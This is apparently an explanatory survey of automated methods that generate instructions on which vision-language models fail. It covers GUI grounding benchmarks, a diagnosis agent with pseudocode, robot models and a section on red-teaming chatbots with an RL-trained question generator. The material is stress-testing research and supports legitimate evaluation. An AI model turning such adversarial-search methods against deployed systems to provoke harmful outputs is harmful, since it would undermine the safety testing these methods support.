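# Automated search for instructions on which vision-language models fail

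## What does it mean to search for instructions that a model fails?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text, screen coordinates or some other output. People use VLMs to answer questions about photographs, control robots and operate computer programs. In all of these uses, the output depends on the wording of the request as well as the image, and a model that follows one correct instruction may fail on another that is just as correct. Automated search for such failures uses one model to write instructions or questions, a second to respond to them, and a third to check the result. Most of these testing methods have been developed since 2024.

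Much of this work concerns grounding, the task of finding the place in an image that a piece of text refers to. When the image shows a graphical user interface (GUI), meaning the windows, menus and buttons of ordinary software, the model receives a screenshot and an instruction and returns the point to click. Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) point out in *GUI-Perturbed* that computer-use agents (programs that operate software by looking at the screen) rely on grounding at every step, so errors compound.

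*Do GUI Grounders Truly Understand UI Elements?* (Jandial, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes an example screenshot of a toolbar with a button labelled Pictures. A user could ask for the Pictures button by name, for the button to the left of Online Pictures, for the icon between Table and Online Pictures, or for the Pictures icon in the Illustrations section. A person would click the same spot each time. These requests are different instruction formulations, or correct ways of saying what to find, and a model can get some of them right and others wrong.

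This happens often enough to be worth searching for. In *BiGrounder*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested 564 screen elements, each with four wordings that people had checked for having the same meaning. Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open-weight VLM, found 73.4% of the elements under at least one wording but only 56.0% under all four, so its success depended on the wording for about one element in six.

### Generator, target and judge

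A search involves three roles. The generator writes the instructions or questions. The target is the model whose failures the search is looking for. The judge decides whether a test item is valid, whether the target's answer is right, or both. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (Jain, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls these roles the questioner, answerer and verifier.

In the Pictures button example, the generator is given the screenshot and told which button is meant, and it writes "select the icon between Table and Online Pictures". The target receives that sentence and the screenshot, with no mark on the button, and returns a point. The judge then checks whether the sentence identifies that button and no other, and whether the point lies on it.

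One model can fill more than one of these roles. Jandial's team used GPT-4.1 both to write instructions and to check them. Part of the judging may not need a model, since a few lines of code can tell whether a point falls inside a rectangle.

### The problem stated formally

Let x be an image, f the target model and q an instruction, so that f(x, q) is the model's output. Write A(x, q) for the set of correct outputs, and V(x, q) = 1 if the instruction is valid: true of the image, possible to carry out, and with one correct answer. The search problem is to find a q such that

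V(x, q) = 1 and f(x, q) ∉ A(x, q).

For screens, A(x, q) is the set of points inside the bounding box, the rectangle that encloses the correct element. Jandial and colleagues define validity using a unique identifier, which is a visual or positional feature, or a combination of them, that matches the intended element and nothing else on the screen. "The icon between Table and Online Pictures" is a unique identifier only if there is exactly one icon between them. For questions about photographs, Jain and colleagues require that a question be grammatical, make sense on its own, be impossible to answer without the image, and have one unambiguous answer.

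Without the validity condition, the search is trivial. Any model will fail on "Click the green Pictures button under the clock" if the screen has no such button, but we learn nothing from that failure. Rewarding a generator only for wrong answers encourages such instructions, because false or ambiguous instructions are the easiest way to get wrong answers. Many apparent failures are questionable even without that incentive. In *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (Qi and Wang, 2026), a person inspected 100 apparent failures of a VLM, and only 45 were clear errors by the model. The error condition is also necessary, because without it any valid instruction would count, whether or not the model fails on it.

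*VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) distinguishes candidates from confirmed failures. It starts with an image and a text that the model handles correctly, then alters one or both. If the output no longer matches the reference answer, the result is a candidate. It becomes a confirmed failure only if a judge finds that the altered input is valid, that its correct answer is unchanged, and that the model's output is wrong. In the main experiment, the judge confirmed 81.7% of candidates. A tester who treated every changed output as a mistake would have counted the rest as failures too.

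Checking whether the model made an error is usually easier than checking whether the instruction is valid. For a click, the error check compares the point's two coordinates with the edges of a known box. Checking validity means confirming that a description fits only one element, so the judge has to consider every other element on the screen and decide what a phrase like "next to" covers. People who build datasets also get this wrong. The *MAI-UI Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of screen-operating models, reports that about 23.3% of instructions in open-source grounding datasets have quality problems.

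The advantage depends on knowing the right answer beforehand, though. When a generator invents a new question about a photograph, there is no box to compare against, and the judge has to work out the answer from the image. Jain and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts had 80% agreement with those of human annotators on whether a question was valid and 75% on whether the target had failed it, so correctness was if anything harder to judge than validity in that setting.

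### Paraphrase, re-description and new questions

A search can vary three different things, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

Paraphrasing changes an instruction's wording but keeps its meaning, as when "click the Pictures button" becomes "press the button labelled Pictures". The four wordings per element in *BiGrounder* are paraphrases.

Re-description identifies the same object by different features. "The button to the left of Online Pictures" refers to the same button as "the Pictures button", but it means something different, and the model needs a different skill to follow it. Wang and colleagues generate re-descriptions with a program that finds the clickable element nearest to the target, checks whether the target is above, below, left or right of it, and fills in a template such as "click on the button above 'Email'". *GoClick* (2026), which presents a small grounding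 model, lists position, appearance, function and combinations of them as features a description can use. The *MAI-UI Technical Report* adds the user's intent, so a request to put a holiday photo on the page could also count as a description of the Pictures button.

A new question changes what the model has to determine. *FuzzingRL* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) turns "What color is the apple?" into "What color is the apple not?" or "Is the apple red or green?". Its generator has eight modes for rewriting questions. One paraphrases the question, and others call for counterfactual, spatial or hypothetical reasoning about the picture.

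In practice, these changes differ in how much of the original answer key can be reused. After a faithful paraphrase, the reference answer is still correct. After a re-description, the bounding box is still correct, but someone has to check that the new description is true and fits only that element. A new question has no reference answer, so the judge must decide both whether the question is valid and what the correct answer is. The more freedom the generator has, the more the result depends on the judge's opinion.

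The boundaries are not sharp. Duan and colleagues warn that a paraphrase can unintentionally change what a question asks. Added context is also hard to classify. *VLM-guided Grounding Expert for Generalised Referring Expression Comprehension* (2026) reports that two grounding models for photographs lost accuracy when context was added to the instruction, whereas paraphrase had smaller and sometimes positive effects. A single figure for "robustness to instructions" would average these effects together.

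### Fixed benchmarks, open loops and closed loops

The traditional way to test a VLM is a fixed benchmark, which uses the same images, instructions and answers for every model so that scores are comparable. But Wang and colleagues observe that the standard screen benchmarks test each screenshot once, with one instruction. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a model trained for operating interfaces, scores 89.7% on one of them, ScreenSpot-v2. On the team's own screenshots, its score fell by 56 percentage points when the instruction located the element by a neighbour instead of naming it, a drop that a benchmark cannot detect if it always names the element.

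An open-loop generator writes many instructions per image without using the target model's answers. Jandial and colleagues used one to build a test set of 1,712 instructions for 100 images, about 17 per element, after automatic filtering and manual review. They gave the same set to 12 models. An open loop can produce many mismatches if it generates enough questions. Qi and Wang generated 2.5 million pairs of yes/no questions from existing photo annotations, and their target, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, contradicted the stored labels on 22.2% of the pairs. However, most of the effort goes into questions the model can already answer.

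In a closed-loop search, the generator bases its next attempts on the target's answers. Jandial's team also built one, the GUI Grounding Diagnosis Agent, which studies the instructions that a model has followed correctly and writes harder ones. *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026), a paper on a small VLM for phones and similar devices, uses both kinds of search. In its "passive mining", the small model answers every item in an existing pool and the pipeline keeps the failures. In its "active discovery", a stronger VLM keeps a catalogue of the small model's weaknesses, each with a severity score and the probes that exposed it, and writes new probes for them. Over successive rounds, this loop found kinds of failure that none of the starting hypotheses covered, including gibberish arithmetic.

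Jain and colleagues call any system "open-loop" if it does not update the generator's weights. They include ConMe, an earlier method that asks a second round of questions based on the target's first answers. ConMe is closed-loop in the broader and more natural sense of that term, because the generator receives feedback through its prompt.

Closing the loop also changes the meaning of the failure rate, the share of valid items that the target gets wrong. On a fixed benchmark, it estimates how often the target errs on similar items. In a closed loop, it rises as the search improves, even though the target hasn't changed.

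### Where the idea comes from

Software engineers have searched for failing inputs since the late 1980s. Miller, Fredriksen and So began after one of them dialled in to a computer on a stormy night and the rain put stray characters on the phone line, which crashed ordinary programs. They then wrote a program called fuzz that produces random characters, and fed its output to almost 90 utilities on seven versions of UNIX. *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (1989; journal version 1990) reports that more than 24% of the utilities crashed or hung.

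Fuzz testing was easy to automate because its definition of failure is simple. According to *Fuzz Testing of Application Reliability*, the project's web page at UW-Madison, a program fails if it crashes or hangs and passes otherwise, even if its response makes no sense. A crash counts as a failure whatever the input, so nobody has to check whether the input was valid. The original method also didn't use the results of earlier tests to choose new inputs. American Fuzzy Lop, which Michał Zalewski released in 2013, added this feedback, creating new inputs from earlier ones to reach more of the program's code. *FuzzingRL*, by Xu and colleagues, takes its name and basic method from this tradition.

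*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to write questions that would draw offensive replies from a chatbot. Both the question generator and the chatbot were built on Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model, and a trained classifier flagged offensive replies. Half a million questions written without feedback drew such replies 3.7% of the time. The team then trained the generator by reinforcement learning, with the classifier's score as reward, and the rate rose above 40%. The chatbot had not got worse, but the generator had learned to repeat a theme that worked, and 78% of its questions now contained the word "invisible", as in asking what someone would do if they were invisible.

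The validity requirement was still light, since a test question only had to contain a question mark. This was reasonable because an offensive reply is a fault whatever the question. The results depended mainly on the classifier, and the team acknowledged that a flawed one could raise false alarms or, worse, miss whole kinds of failure.

*Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) applied the approach to systems that connect text and images. Its pipeline, MultiMon, searches for failures of CLIP, a model whose text encoder turns sentences into vectors and is used in many image generators. MultiMon first scans a large collection of sentences for pairs that CLIP encodes almost identically but a second text model rates as different in meaning, such as "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups". At least one sentence in such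 a pair must lead to a wrong result, so the pipeline can detect an error without knowing the right answer. GPT-4 then reads 150 of these pairs, describes the general patterns behind them, such as ignoring negation or quantifiers, and writes new pairs that fit those patterns.

MultiMon produced 14 patterns of failure. In a manual evaluation, five text-to-image systems erred on 80.0% of its pairs, against 20.5% for a baseline. Finding the patterns depended on evidence from CLIP's behaviour. When the team asked language models to name likely failures without showing them the collected pairs, they named only 2 of the 14 patterns, and new pairs written from their descriptions met the test for near-identical encoding only 29.3% of the time on average.

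## How much does the way an instruction is put change what a model does?

A search for failing instructions can only work if a model responds differently to different correct instructions for the same thing. Jandial and colleagues measured this for screens with their GUI Grounding Sensitivity Benchmark, an open-loop test set of 1,712 instructions. It covers 100 Windows desktop screenshots, each with one target element. All the instructions for a screenshot have the same correct answer, so if the model's answer changes, the cause is either the instruction or randomness in the model.

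### Building the test set

The team started with 173 screenshots from two existing datasets, ScreenSpot and OmniAct. OmniParser, a program that detects interface elements, supplied a bounding box and any visible text for each element. GPT-4.1, a VLM from OpenAI, discarded screenshots that were too simple and scored elements by how easily a model might confuse them with others, for instance because they looked like a neighbour, sat in a tight group or had a similar function. From the highest-scoring elements, the pipeline picked the one with the largest product of visibility and box area, a step the team added because GPT-4.1 often described small elements wrongly. GPT-4.1 also removed cases with faulty boxes, which left 100 screenshots.

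The chosen elements are unusually easy to confuse, which should raise the failure rate, but they are also large and clearly visible, which should lower it. The benchmark is therefore good for comparing instructions and models, but not for estimating how often a model misclicks in ordinary office work.

GPT-4.1 then wrote many instructions for each element, combining its appearance with its immediate neighbours, its wider surroundings or the section of the window it belongs to. Many of these were wrong, so GPT-4.1 also ran three checks. In the correctness check, it viewed the element with a box drawn around it and checked that everything in the instruction was visible and accurately described. This let through loose uses of "next to" and "between", so the position check repeated this with strict definitions, under which "next" means immediately adjacent. In the uniqueness check, GPT-4.1 counted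 the other elements that the instruction could reasonably describe.

Instructions based only on relative position could still be ambiguous, since "the icon between the list and the sidebar" may fit several icons. GPT-4.1 checked these instructions again on a crop around the element and added visual details to any that failed. Finally, people reviewed the instructions by hand. This mattered because some ambiguous instructions had passed the automatic checks, and the paper includes examples.

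### Three measures, with an example

Suppose a model receives K instructions for one element and returns the points c₁, …, c_K. Let c̄ be the average of those points, b the element's bounding box and diag(b) the length of the box's diagonal. The first two measures are

d_mean = (1/K) Σₖ |cₖ − c̄| / diag(b)

d_worst = maxₖ |cₖ − c̄| / diag(b)

The benchmark's mean distance and worst distance are each averaged over all the screenshots. Dividing by the diagonal makes distances comparable between large and small buttons. The third measure, the out-of-box rate, is the failure rate on this set of instructions, meaning the share for which the point falls outside the box.

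Suppose a button is 40 pixels wide and 30 high, with corners at (100, 100) and (140, 130), so its diagonal is 50 pixels. A model gets four instructions. For three of them it clicks (120, 115), the centre of the button, and for the fourth it clicks (200, 115), which is on another button. The average point is (140, 115). Three clicks are 20 pixels from that point and one is 60 pixels away, so the mean is 30 pixels. Divided by the diagonal, the mean distance is 30/50 = 0.6 and the worst distance is 60/50 = 1.2. The out-of-box rate is 25%, because one of the four clicks is outside the button.

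If the model had clicked (200, 115) all four times, both distances would be zero but the out-of-box rate would be 100%, because the distances measure consistency rather than accuracy. Harmless variation can also increase them. A model that clicks a different corner of the button each time has a mean distance of 0.5 without ever missing. The out-of-box rate is therefore the safer guide to whether a model interpreted the instructions correctly.

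### Results for twelve models

The team tested 12 models from 2024 and 2025. The table gives each model's results on the full set of descriptions, then on a separate test in which the team reworded only the clearest instructions. The last column gives accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro, a standard benchmark of high-resolution screenshots from professional software. Jandial's team collected these figures from other papers.

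| Model | Out-of-box rate, all descriptions (%) | Mean distance, all descriptions | Out-of-box rate, clear instructions reworded (%) | Mean distance, clear instructions reworded | ScreenSpot-Pro accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 13.52 | 0.322 | 2.96 | 0.163 | 36.6 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 20.61 | 0.302 | 2.50 | 0.102 | 61.6 |
| UGround-V1-7B | 22.55 | 0.318 | 1.28 | 0.072 | 31.1 |
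| InfiGUI-R1-3B | 26.52 | 0.385 | 2.42 | 0.102 | 35.7 |
| UI-R1-E-3B | 26.75 | 0.421 | 2.28 | 0.104 | 33.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 28.44 | 0.506 | 2.73 | 0.132 | 47.6 |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 29.96 | 0.464 | 1.32 | 0.097 | 18.9 |
| UGround-V1-2B | 39.54 | 0.622 | 3.07 | 0.081 | 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.20 | 0.455 | 4.82 | 0.110 | 27.6 |
| ShowUI-2B | 47.20 | 0.642 | 6.56 | 0.216 | 7.7 |
| Jedi-3B | 76.20 | 0.916 | 13.97 | 0.737 | 36.1 |
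| Jedi-7B | 77.39 | 1.043 | 7.58 | 0.715 | 39.5 |

OpenAI's agent Operator had the lowest out-of-box rate, but it still missed on about one instruction in seven. OpenAI also made GPT-4.1, which wrote the instructions. UI-TARS-1.5-7B and UGround-V1-7B had lower mean and worst distances than Operator, probably because Operator's misses, though rarer, land further away. The paper's claim that Operator is the least sensitive model is therefore true only of the out-of-box rate.

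Jandial and colleagues conclude that a good score on existing benchmarks does not show that a model understands screen elements. UI-TARS-1.5-7B is far ahead of Operator on ScreenSpot-Pro but behind it on their test, and the order of Qwen2.5-VL-32B and UGround-V1-7B also reverses between the two tests. The ScreenSpot-Pro score of 61.6% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B is doubtful and may belong to a larger version of the model. Shi and colleagues list it at 49.6% and Wang and colleagues at 42.0%, but either score would still put it above Operator.

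Much of the mismatch between the two benchmarks comes from the two Jedi models, though. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation between ScreenSpot-Pro accuracy and success on the full set of descriptions is about 0.30 for all 12 models, but about 0.77 without the Jedi models. The standard benchmark was therefore a fair but imperfect guide for most of these models. Jedi-7B's result is hard to attribute to a technical error such as misread coordinates, because the model hit the target on more than 92% of the reworded clear instructions.

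The team also varied the screenshots. Cropping the image around the target element made it easier to see, yet the out-of-box rate rose for eight of the 12 models, including from 20.61% to 33.24% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B. Poor visibility therefore can't explain most of the misses. Placing the screenshot as a smaller window on a desktop background made all 12 models perform worse, and Operator's out-of-box rate rose to 33.06%.

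### Rewording and re-description

To test rewording, the team introduced spelling errors, replaced words with synonyms and paraphrased whole instructions. Ten of the 12 models missed on fewer than 7% of the reworded instructions. UGround-V1-7B's mean distance was about 0.07, against 0.32 on the full set, where the instructions identify the element by different features. The team takes this to mean that the models handle language well but handle the relationships between elements on the screen poorly.

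This comparison changes both the wording and the difficulty of the instructions. The team reworded only the clearest and most direct instructions, which it expected the models to follow well, while the full set includes many vague and difficult ones. The comparison therefore doesn't show how a synonym or a spelling error affects a model's performance on an instruction it can barely follow.

The *BiGrounder* experiment by Shi and colleagues, which used four wordings per element, suggests that rewording matters more on harder tests. Qwen3-VL-4B got only 65.3% of the original instructions right, and its success depended on the wording for 17.4% of the elements. After the model was trained on varied instructions that it had written itself, that share was still 14.8%.

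Wang and colleagues provide better evidence on re-description because they changed only the description. For 390 steps from recorded sessions on websites, they compared instructions that named the element with instructions, written from templates, that located it by a neighbouring element. No language model wrote the instructions, and people checked the samples for errors and ambiguity. With the neighbour-based instructions, accuracy fell most for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, by 56 points, from 91.0% to 35.0%. It fell from 92.8% to 65.8% for GTA1-7B and from 86.9% to 45.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Shrinking the page to 70% of its size lowered these models' accuracy by only 3 to 8 points.

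The three models share a base. UI-TARS-1.5-7B is Qwen2.5-VL-7B with extensive further training on interfaces, and it did better than Qwen2.5-VL-7B on named elements but worse on elements located by a neighbour. GTA1-7B then added reinforcement learning with a reward for correct clicks, and did much better on elements located by a neighbour but only slightly better on named ones. Letting UI-TARS-1.5-7B reason in writing before it answered narrowed its gap from 63.3 points to 48.7, so the model could work out some of the relationships when it took intermediate steps.

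Jandial's team found a similar pattern when it sorted instructions by specificity, from those that combined clear visual and positional details to those that gave only a position. Models missed the target more often as the instructions became less specific. But longer descriptions aren't always better, and *ScaleDiag* (2026) notes that it is still unclear which added details help a model find its target and which only add description. The team's Diagnosis Agent tries to find the descriptions that cause trouble for a particular model.

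### Questions about photographs

*PARC* (Schmalfuss, Chang and colleagues, 2025) made a related comparison for multiple-choice questions about images. It tested 22 VLMs from 2023 and 2024 on seven datasets with 11 kinds of variation, six of them in the text. Three of the text variations turned the question into an instruction, shortened it or made it wordier, without changing its meaning. The other three changed the correct answer by adding "not", substituting an antonym, or swapping "more" and "less". For example, "Which animal has longer fur?" became "Which animal has shorter fur?"

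Adding "not" to a question with three options usually leaves two correct answers, so a guess is more likely to be right. To allow for this, the team rescaled each score s by the score r that random guessing would get:

s_calibrated = (s − r) / (1 − r), when s is at least r.

With two options, a model that is right 75% of the time scores 0.5, halfway between guessing and perfect accuracy. A model that does worse than guessing gets a negative score.

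On this scale, average accuracy was 0.49 for the original questions, 0.46 for instructions, 0.45 for short versions and 0.42 for wordy ones. With antonyms it fell to 0.24. The team also measured consistency, which is whether a model gives the same answer after a rewording and a different one after a change of meaning. Consistency ranged from 0.63 to 0.78 for the three rewordings but was 0.35 for "not" and 0.09 for antonyms. On comparisons of indoor scenes from one dataset, NYU-Depth V2, the antonym score was −0.34, meaning that models tended to give the same answer to opposite questions.

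As in the screen experiments, rewording does less damage here than other changes, although the loss from 0.49 to 0.42 for extra words is not trivial. However, *PARC* has no equivalent of re-description, because its changes of meaning also change the correct answer.

### Robots that ignore the instruction

Vision-language-action models take camera images and an instruction and output robot movements. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten of them on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, after changing one of seven things, such as the camera position, the lighting or the instruction. A language model rewrote the instructions by adding irrelevant conversation, replacing object names with common-sense descriptions, or altering the reasoning needed to follow them.

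Rewriting the instructions lowered OpenVLA's success rate the most, from 76.5% to 26.8%. It had the least effect on a later variant trained on all four groups of LIBERO tasks, which fell from 97.6% to 83.6%. The average loss was 25.3 percentage points, the second smallest among the seven kinds of change.

That looks like moderate robustness to language, so the team tested whether the models were using the instruction at all. They gave OpenVLA-OFT, another of the better performers, a blank instruction, and its success rate on one group of object-picking tasks hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, replacing "pick up the alphabet soup" with "pick up the tomato sauce", success dropped almost to zero, and the robot often carried out the original task anyway. It had learned which movement went with which scene, so rewording the instruction made little difference.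 Like the model that clicks the same wrong point every time, it can be consistent without being correct, so a test of consistency should include instructions that require a different action.

When robots do use the instruction, small changes in wording can matter far more than they did for the screen models. Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, report that the model π0.5 turned on a simulated stove in 100% of trials when told to "switch on the stove" and in 2% when told to "switch on the hot plate". Replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered its success rate by 56 percentage points. They tested each phrase on 50 layouts of the scene and removed cases where the less successful phrase could have referred to another object.

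They compared 426 pairs of phrases in this way. For tasks that π0.5 had trained on, 44% of pairs showed a statistically significant difference of at least 18 points. For other tasks the figure was 5%, about what chance would produce at their significance threshold. Convoluted instructions lowered success from 97% to 47% on the trained tasks and made no measurable difference on the rest. Watts and Cui infer that the model attends to language only where it was trained to. Sensitivity to wording can therefore be a sign that a robot is using the instruction, even if only by matching it to memorised phrases.

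### Newer models

*ΔWAM* (2026) presents a more recent robot model that succeeds on 91.2% of the *LIBERO-Plus* tasks with rewritten instructions, against 98.2% of the original tasks. This loss of 7 points is half the smallest loss that Fei's team found. But the rewrites keep the original goal, so a model could score high on them while ignoring the instruction. A high score on a test with swapped goals would rule that out.

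Progress on screens has been faster. The highest ScreenSpot-Pro score among the 12 models in Jandial's study was the doubtful 61.6%, and Operator scored 36.6%. *GroundAnything* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports 93.17% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 75.96% for its own model, which has only 4 billion parameters. It also reports that the small model scores 95.60% on ScreenSpot-v2 and 81.21% on OSWorld-G, another benchmark of desktop screenshots, though GPT-6 Astra scores higher on both. Zooming in also helps other systems reach high scores. *MHVF* (2026) lists 87.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro for GPT-5.5 with successive cropping and 80.1% for GUI-Owl-1.5-8B with a zoom step.

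The out-of-box rates from 2024 and 2025 should therefore not be used as estimates for current models. Newer models probably handle re-descriptions better as well, since the two rankings agreed closely outside the Jedi family. How much better is uncertain, because ScreenSpot-Pro gives each target only one instruction. Jedi-7B did respectably on such a test but still missed on three-quarters of the alternative descriptions.

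## How does an agent turn a model's successes into instructions it fails?

Jandial and colleagues introduce the GUI Grounding Diagnosis Agent in the same paper as the sensitivity benchmark. The agent searches for instructions that one model fails on one screen element, whereas the benchmark gives every model the same instructions. The agent is a program that repeatedly prompts GPT-4.1 to write and check instructions, and runs the target model on the results.

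The agent works from instructions that the target model followed correctly, which are plentiful at the start of a search. UGround-V1-7B, one of the two models the team tried the agent on, had followed about 77% of the benchmark's instructions correctly.

### The steps

The agent begins with a screenshot, an element with a known bounding box, and seed instructions written and checked automatically for the benchmark. The target model clicks in response to each seed, and the agent records whether the click falls inside the box.

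GPT-4.1 then receives the successful instructions. The prompt asks why each one caused no ambiguity and which cues or phrasing made the element easy to tell apart. The same prompt asks for a plan, meaning a strategy for writing instructions that the target might fail. To keep the plan close to difficulties that a model could really have, the prompt lists four heuristics, which are easiest to understand with the Pictures button in mind:

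- Spatial traps use positions relative to nearby elements. "Left of Online Pictures" mentions a button that the model could click by mistake.
- Lookalikes share a colour, size or icon with the correct element, as two buttons that both show a small photograph would.
- Functional overlap means that another element does something similar. Pictures and Online Pictures both put an image on the page.
- Nearby text can match the instruction better than the correct element does. The word "Pictures" appears in both labels.

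GPT-4.1 then writes a batch of new instructions that follow the plan, with a short reason for each. The target tries them all, and the agent keeps those that lead to a click outside the box. It repeats the planning and writing until it has five such instructions or has completed ten rounds.

The agent has not yet checked whether the new instructions are correct. GPT-4.1 now gets the screenshot and all the failing instructions and decides which are correct. The team has it check them together because each instruction may mention a different detail of the element, so a detail that is wrong in one may be right in another. If none is correct, the agent records no failure for that screenshot.

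If several instructions are correct, GPT-4.1 lists every element that matches each one even loosely, and the agent chooses the instruction with the fewest matches. In the paper's example, a photo icon in the bottom right would loosely match "click the photos icon in the top left". This rule partly offsets the heuristics, because the plan aims for confusion between elements but the agent keeps the least confusing instruction that still made the target fail. That instruction is also the most convincing evidence of a fault in the target.

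In pseudocode, the procedure is:

```
input:  screenshot I, element e with bounding box b, target model M
output: one instruction that M fails, or none

seeds  <- instructions for e from the benchmark's pipeline
easy   <- the seeds for which M clicks inside b
failed <- empty list

repeat up to 10 times, while failed has fewer than 5 entries:
    reasons, plan <- GPT-4.1(I, e, easy, four heuristics)
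    new           <- GPT-4.1(I, e, plan)
    for each instruction q in new:
        if M(I, q) lies outside b:   add q to failed
        otherwise:                   add q to easy

correct <- the entries of failed that GPT-4.1 accepts
           after viewing all of them together with I
if correct is empty:  return none

for each q in correct:
    matches(q) <- number of elements that GPT-4.1 lists
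                  as fitting q at least loosely
return the q with the fewest matches
```

The paper doesn't explicitly say that new instructions the target follows are added to the list of easy ones, but without that step every round would start from the same evidence. It also doesn't specify whether a seed that already fails counts towards the five, and the pseudocode assumes that it doesn't.

### A run on the Pictures button

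The seeds are the paper's four instructions for this button, such as "select the icon between Table and Online Pictures". The rest of this run is invented for illustration.

Suppose the target clicks the correct button for all four instructions. GPT-4.1 suggests that three of them give the button's label, which the target can read on the screen, and that the other names both neighbours. It proposes leaving out the label and describing the neighbours by what they do. In the first round, the target correctly follows "click the first icon in the Illustrations section", so the agent adds that instruction to the easy ones. After two rounds, the agent has five instructions that the target fails.

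| Invented instruction | Target's click | Result of the joint check | Loose matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click the icon just left of the one for adding images from the web | Online Pictures | Correct | 2 |
| Click the button for adding a photo saved on this computer | Online Pictures | Correct | 3 |
| Click the icon for adding an image | Online Pictures | Rejected: fits two buttons | – |
| Click the icon just right of Online Pictures | Shapes | Rejected: false | – |
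| Click the second icon in the Illustrations section | Online Pictures | Rejected: false | – |

The agent returns the instruction about the icon to the left of the web images icon. That instruction loosely matches Pictures and Table, which are both to the left of the web images icon. The instruction about a saved photo loosely matches Pictures, Online Pictures and a screenshot button.

The target followed the instruction exactly when it clicked Shapes, but the click counted as a failure because the agent compares it with the box around Pictures. Grounding models of this kind also tend to return a point even when an instruction makes no sense. *UGround-V1-2B (Qwen2-VL-Based)*, OSUNLP and Orby AI's web page for a smaller model in the UGround family, recommends a prompt that tells the model to infer the most relevant element if the description is unclear. The box test is therefore likely to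 count a false or ambiguous instruction as a failure, and only the selection step can remove it.

### Do the heuristics describe real weaknesses?

The spatial heuristic has good independent support, because Wang and colleagues measured large losses when an instruction located an element by its neighbour. The same paper gives an example of lookalike confusion, in which a model mistakes the formula bar in Google Sheets for the browser's search bar because both are white rectangles near the top of the screen.

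It is less clear that models fail these instructions because they are drawn to the wrong neighbour. In *GUI-Primitives*, Jahin and Parvez (2026) tested 19 VLMs on 994 items in which changing a relation, such as "left" to "right", moves the correct answer from one candidate element to another. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, clicked the correct element on only about 32% of items. But between 60% and 92% of clicks, depending on the model, landed on neither candidate. For most relations, including left and right, above and below, and nearest and farthest, clicks that landed on a candidate were usually on the correct one. Drawing visible marks on both candidates raised GPT-5's accuracy from 30% to 87%.

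Spatial instructions often fail because the model can't find either candidate element, rather than because it mistakes a neighbouring element for the target. About 70% of the items use artificial screens, but the share of clicks that missed both elements was even higher on the real screenshots.

The agent's name includes the word "diagnosis", but the box test confirms only that the target failed, not GPT-4.1's account of why. Jandial's team doesn't report how often the missed clicks landed on the elements that the plans meant as traps. A second instruction that removes only the supposed cause would be a simple way to check whether the target then succeeds.

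### What the success rate measures

Jandial and colleagues ran the agent on 50 images with two target models, UGround-V1-7B and ShowUI-2B. They limited the test because of OpenAI's price for GPT-4.1. People judged whether each final instruction was correct, and the team reports a success rate of up to 84%.

It would be easy to read this as the agent defeating the target on 84% of screens. In fact, a run can end in three ways. The agent may return nothing, return a failing instruction that is correct, or return a failing instruction that is false or ambiguous. If C is the number of correct failing instructions and W the number of wrong ones, then

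success rate = C / (C + W).

The formula measures the precision of the search, the share of reported failures that are real. It leaves out runs that return nothing, so an agent that returned a real failure for one of 50 images, and nothing for the other 49, would score 100%. It also leaves out the many instructions that the target followed during the search.

This is a sensible measure for a fault-finding tool, since developers want to know how much of its output to believe. Human labels also make the figure more trustworthy than GPT-4.1's own verdicts would, but the paper doesn't report how many people labelled each instruction or how often they agreed.

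### How many failures the agent found

The text of the paper gives percentages without counts, but the counts can be inferred from a later test in which the team ran the correct failing instructions on other models. For the UGround instructions, all the resulting percentages are multiples of 1/32, such as 34.38% (11/32) and 59.38% (19/32), which suggests that 32 instructions were correct. This fits the paper's 82.1% success rate for UGround, which matches 32/39. For ShowUI, most of the percentages are multiples of 1/36 (two fit 1/35 instead), and 36/43 rounds to 84%.

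| Inferred from the published percentages | UGround-V1-7B | ShowUI-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Images searched (published) | 50 | 50 |
| Images with a final failing instruction | 39 | 43 |
| Correct failing instructions | 32 | 36 |
| Success rate | 82% | 84% |
| 95% interval for the success rate | 67–91% | 70–92% |
| Correct failing instructions as a share of all images | 64% | 72% |

If these counts are right, the agent produced a correct instruction that the model failed for roughly two-thirds of the images, which is useful but well below the headline figure.

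The intervals use Wilson's method, which Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend for small tests, along with Bayesian intervals. The more common method assumes that the observed proportion varies according to a normal distribution, and it gives intervals that are too narrow when there are few test items. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. For an observed proportion p from n items, with z = 1.96, Wilson's 95% interval is

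[p + z²/(2n) ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

With p = 32/39 and n = 39, this gives a plausible range of 0.67 to 0.91 for UGround's true precision. The two intervals overlap almost completely, so the difference between 82% and 84% is no evidence that the agent works better on ShowUI. The intervals cover only chance variation among similar images, not labelling mistakes or software unlike the Windows programs in the test.

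### What planning and selection contribute

The team tested two parts of the agent by removing them, using UGround as the target.

Without the planning step, the agent found about as many failing instructions, but a much smaller share of them were correct. This is a little surprising, because the plan is meant to make the target fail. A likely explanation is that GPT-4.1 can always make an instruction harder by making it vague or slightly false, and a plan gives it a legitimate way to make it harder instead. The experiment doesn't test this.

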